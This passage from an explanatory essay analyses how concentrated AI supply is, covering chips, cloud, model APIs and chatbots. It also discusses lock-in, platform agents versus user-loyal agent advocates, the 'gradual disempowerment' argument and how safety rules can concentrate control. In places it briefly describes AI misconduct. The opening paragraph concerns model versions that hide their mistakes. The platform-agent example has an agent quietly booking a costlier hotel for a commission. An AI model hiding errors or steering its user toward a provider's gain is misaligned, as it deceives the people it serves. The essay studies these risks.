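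One round of customer choices wouldn't show that hiding mistakes becomes more common over time. To test that, the provider would have to base new versions on the ones customers kept, repeat this for several generations, and compare the results with versions descended from randomly chosen parents. If hiding mistakes became more common only in the line customers had chosen, selection would be the cause. Publishing each version's error rate could then make selection work in customers' favor, but it wouldn't affect copies that spread without anyone choosing them.

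## Few providers, and whose wishes the economy answers

Customers who learn a model's error rate can act on it only if another provider offers something better. In a town with 10,000 bread eaters and one bakery, the baker sets the price and decides what goes into the dough. AI has over a billion users, but the third premise of the case for AI depends on how many suppliers those users can choose from. The sixth premise, that influence stays spread out, requires even more, because a supplier can also gain power over what people see and do.

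### How concentrated the supply is

The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated a market is. It is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and $n$ firms of equal size score $10{,}000/n$. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated above 1,800.

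Businesses often use AI through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to a provider's model. A report by a venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on this, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The index is therefore

$$55^2 + 31^2 + 9^2 = 3{,}025 + 961 + 81 = 4{,}067,$$

plus at most 25 for the remaining 5% of the market. Two and a half firms of equal size, if such a thing were possible, would score about the same.

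The table gives the index for four layers of AI supply. The chip figure comes from the research group Epoch AI, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gives nearly the same figure. The cloud shares come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026), and the chatbot share comes from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

| Layer | What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
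|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI computing power, by chip designer | Nvidia over 60% | Over 3,600 |
| Cloud | World spending on cloud services, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,350 |
| Models | Business spending on APIs, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,070 |
| Chatbots | Sessions on six services, September 2026 | ChatGPT over 81% | Over 6,500 |

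The cloud layer looks the least concentrated, but its figures cover all cloud services, not just AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. They rent the rest from companies including Google, which sells competing models. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI computing power, so others still have some to use.

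The index also depends on how one defines the market. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, used a different count from the one in the table and reported in June that ChatGPT had less than half of the market. With a 50% share, ChatGPT would add 2,500 to the index instead of more than 6,500.

### Where the 88% comes from

People who warn about concentration often say that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' API use. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), for example, cites this figure. Its author works for Reflection, a company that promotes open-weight models and would gain from worries about closed ones, but the figure comes from Menlo's *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). Menlo surveyed 495 American decision-makers in November 2025 about how much of their AI work ran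 on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's operations, and checked the results against published financial figures. It estimated the shares at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its figures put first. Other surveys put OpenAI first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI at about 56% of spending. If that figure is right, OpenAI's share alone would put the index above 3,100. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that when 162 companies named their main platform for building agents, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. The same three companies lead in all of these surveys.

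Menlo's new estimate of the three companies' share of spending is 95%, up from 88%, which raises the index from about 2,770 to 4,070. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), the estimate draws on a September 2026 survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. But shares of spending understate the importance of open-weight models. These models handle 19% of American businesses' tokens, up from 11% a year earlier, but receive only 4% of the money because they cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with 70 cents for closed models. The 19% is more relevant to a business that wants to know whether it could manage without the leading providers.

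Spending on open models is just as concentrated. Moonshot's Kimi has 61% of it, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Llama 7% and Qwen 3%, which gives an index of about 4,100. But a large share gives Moonshot less power than it would give a closed provider, because customers who have downloaded Kimi can keep using it whatever Moonshot does.

### Will the leaders stay ahead?

Training favors large providers because it costs about the same however many customers they have. Suppose a model costs $5 billion a year to develop, plus $100 a year for each customer it serves. A provider with 100 million customers breaks even by charging each of them $150 a year, while one with 10 million has to charge $600.

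Customers also tend to stay with their provider. In an earlier Menlo survey, only 11% of teams had changed provider within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same one (The National Law Review, *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 2025). This could be a sign of lock-in, where switching is so hard that customers put up with a worse product, or they may stay because they are satisfied.

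Yet the leaders keep changing. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share of API spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, and Google's fell from 21% to 9% over the following year. These swings are possible even if few customers leave, because the market is growing fast. Business spending on AI grew 5.4 times in the year to September 2026. If API spending grew as quickly, Google's sales more than doubled even as its share fell. Newcomers can win new business even when existing customers are hard to move, but this will become more difficult once growth slows.

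Cheap rivals limit what the leading providers can charge less than one might expect. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) lists American models at prices from $4.25 to $50 per million output tokens, and argues that a model's failures matter more than its price. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, an expensive one costs $5 and succeeds 90% of the time, and each failure costs $20 of an employee's time. A finished task then costs $50 on average with the cheap model and about $8 with the expensive one. Open-weight models therefore hold down the leaders' prices mainly for tasks that both do about equally well.

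### Whose agent is it?

A provider has more power over users when its AI acts for them as well as answering their questions. According to Menlo Ventures, agents already account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use hundreds of models.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) call an agent a "platform agent" if a platform company controls it and it serves that company's interests. Platforms are businesses, such as Amazon, that stand between buyers and sellers. An "agent advocate" represents only its user, as a lawyer should represent a client. It could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

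Suppose two hotels suit a traveler equally well. One costs $150, and the other costs $165 and pays the platform a $25 commission. An agent advocate books the first, but a platform agent may book the second, and the traveler may never learn that the first had a room. People can sometimes get around today's platforms, for example by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to become harder when people have an agent search for them.

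An agent that has learned a user's habits over several years is also hard to leave. Suppose a rival's agent would be worth $20 a month less to her for the first six months, while it learns her habits, and $5 a month more after that. Switching would leave her $120 worse off after six months, and she would need another two years to make up the loss.

Kapoor and colleagues think platform agents are the likely outcome unless someone intervenes, because platforms already have the users and data, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. They also point out that companies can use alignment techniques to restrict what users do. The same methods that stop a model from helping a fraudster can enforce any other rule the company chooses, legitimate or not.

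Their first proposal is to give the public broad access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They also want open standards for safety and for letting different companies' agents work together, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. Standards could reduce lock-in if they let the user take her agent's record of her habits to a rival. Independent models are harder to provide safely, because no company could stop a fraudster from using them. An agent advocate serves only its user, so it would also write the landlord's letters to frighten his tenants.

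### Wishes backed by money

Even with many providers and loyal agents, a wish counts in a market only as far as somebody can pay for it. Suppose a laboratory that uses AI to develop treatments has room for one more project. A thousand wealthy people would each pay $2,000 for a wrinkle treatment, and 100,000 poor people would each pay $10 for a cure for a parasite. If both projects cost the same, the laboratory earns more from the wrinkle treatment, which brings in $2 million rather than $1 million. The outcome may well be Pareto efficient, as it was when one person had all ten loaves.

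Most people's purchasing power comes from their work. If AI takes over that work and nothing replaces their wages, businesses will have less reason to make what those people want. Adam Smith's landlord fed the people around him because he needed their labor, and he would no longer need it if machines cooked and cleaned for him.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies in this way even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

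Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present. They attribute this partly to deliberate actions like voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, but more to the fact that these institutions can't run without people. Consumers can reliably buy coffee because they have money to spend, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. Governments likewise depend on taxes from their citizens' labor.

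Next, AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most jobs, including management. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. People stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes them easier to replace. Strikes then lose their force, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented.

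Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the damage spreads from the economy to politics, which people would normally use to correct the economy. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, win more favorable rules and profit further. AI also makes institutions better at pursuing harmful goals that they already reward, such as keeping people hooked on an app. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be permanent.

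People could become richer as this happens. Suppose total income is 100, of which wages are 60, and AI raises the total to 400 and wages to 80. Workers can buy a third more than before, but their share of income has fallen from 60% to 20%, so most of what the economy produces is for someone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

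### Ownership, taxes and votes

People can do without wages if they own the machines that replace them. Many workers already own shares in AI companies through their pension funds. But wealth is much less evenly distributed than the ability to work, and someone who has lost her wages and has no savings can't buy shares.

Taxes could give a share of profits to people who own nothing. In the example, profits are 320 out of 400. If the government took half of them and paid the money to workers, their income would rise from 80 to 240, which is again 60% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people well off, but expect them to lose their role in economic decisions anyway. This seems too pessimistic about consumption, since people who receive 60% of all income can spend it as they like. Their dependence on the government is more worrying, because it could cut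 the payments once workers can no longer strike.

Voters could stop the government from cutting it. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, whereas rulers of some other oil states have used the money to avoid answering to their people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a new source of income if they are already in place. But Norway and the democracies that pay pensions still need workers, so neither example shows what happens when a state needs hardly anybody's work. The dispute is largely about whether people would keep their political power after losing their economic bargaining power. If they might not, it would be safer to set up broad ownership or redistribution while they still have both.

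### Labor's share of income

If AI replaces people's work on a large scale, labor's share of income should fall. Kulveit and colleagues report that labor's share of American GDP stayed around 60% for over a century.

AI would be only one possible cause of a decline in labor's share of income. By some measures, the American labor share was already falling in the early 2000s, before language models were in wide use, and economists have blamed foreign competition, weaker unions, dominant companies and older kinds of automation. AI can also lower the share without replacing any workers. If wages rise from 50 to 54 while chip makers' profits help lift total income from 100 to 110, labor's share falls from 50% to about 49%.

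Menlo found that 55% of the growth in business spending on AI came from new budgets, not existing budgets for software or labor. This suggests that so far companies haven't paid for AI mainly by cutting wages, though a budget doesn't record the people a company decided not to hire. Better evidence that AI is reducing labor's share of income would be a share that fell fastest in the industries that use AI most, after allowing for trade and the other causes. Even that would support only the economic part of the argument, since people can lose income without losing political influence.

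### When safety measures concentrate control

Measures against misuse can leave fewer companies providing AI. Suppose every provider has to spend $50 million a year on safety tests and monitoring. This is 0.1% of revenue for a provider that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting weaker models would spare most small companies this expense, but not one that had built a strong model on a small budget.

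Monitoring also gives providers and governments power over users. Whoever decides which customers are legitimate defenders can favor friends and shut out critics, and a government can enforce its wishes more easily when it needs to command only three companies. If AI also does the work of officials and soldiers, the government no longer has to worry that they will refuse orders. Safety measures could then speed up the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

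The World Economic Forum article argues for open weights because of the danger of concentration, and says that openness "distributes the ability to manage" risk. The article's author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in favor of open-weight models. The argument has some force, but openness also gives more people the ability to cause harm, and in biology attackers may benefit before defenders do.

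Some safety measures create much less control than others. A DNA company that checks its orders can stop a dangerous purchase without deciding who may use AI. A published safety standard, with independent testers and a right of appeal to a court, gives officials less power than a license they can withdraw whenever they like. Giving each rule an expiry date would also help, because established providers that benefit from a rule have a reason to lobby for it long after the danger has passed.
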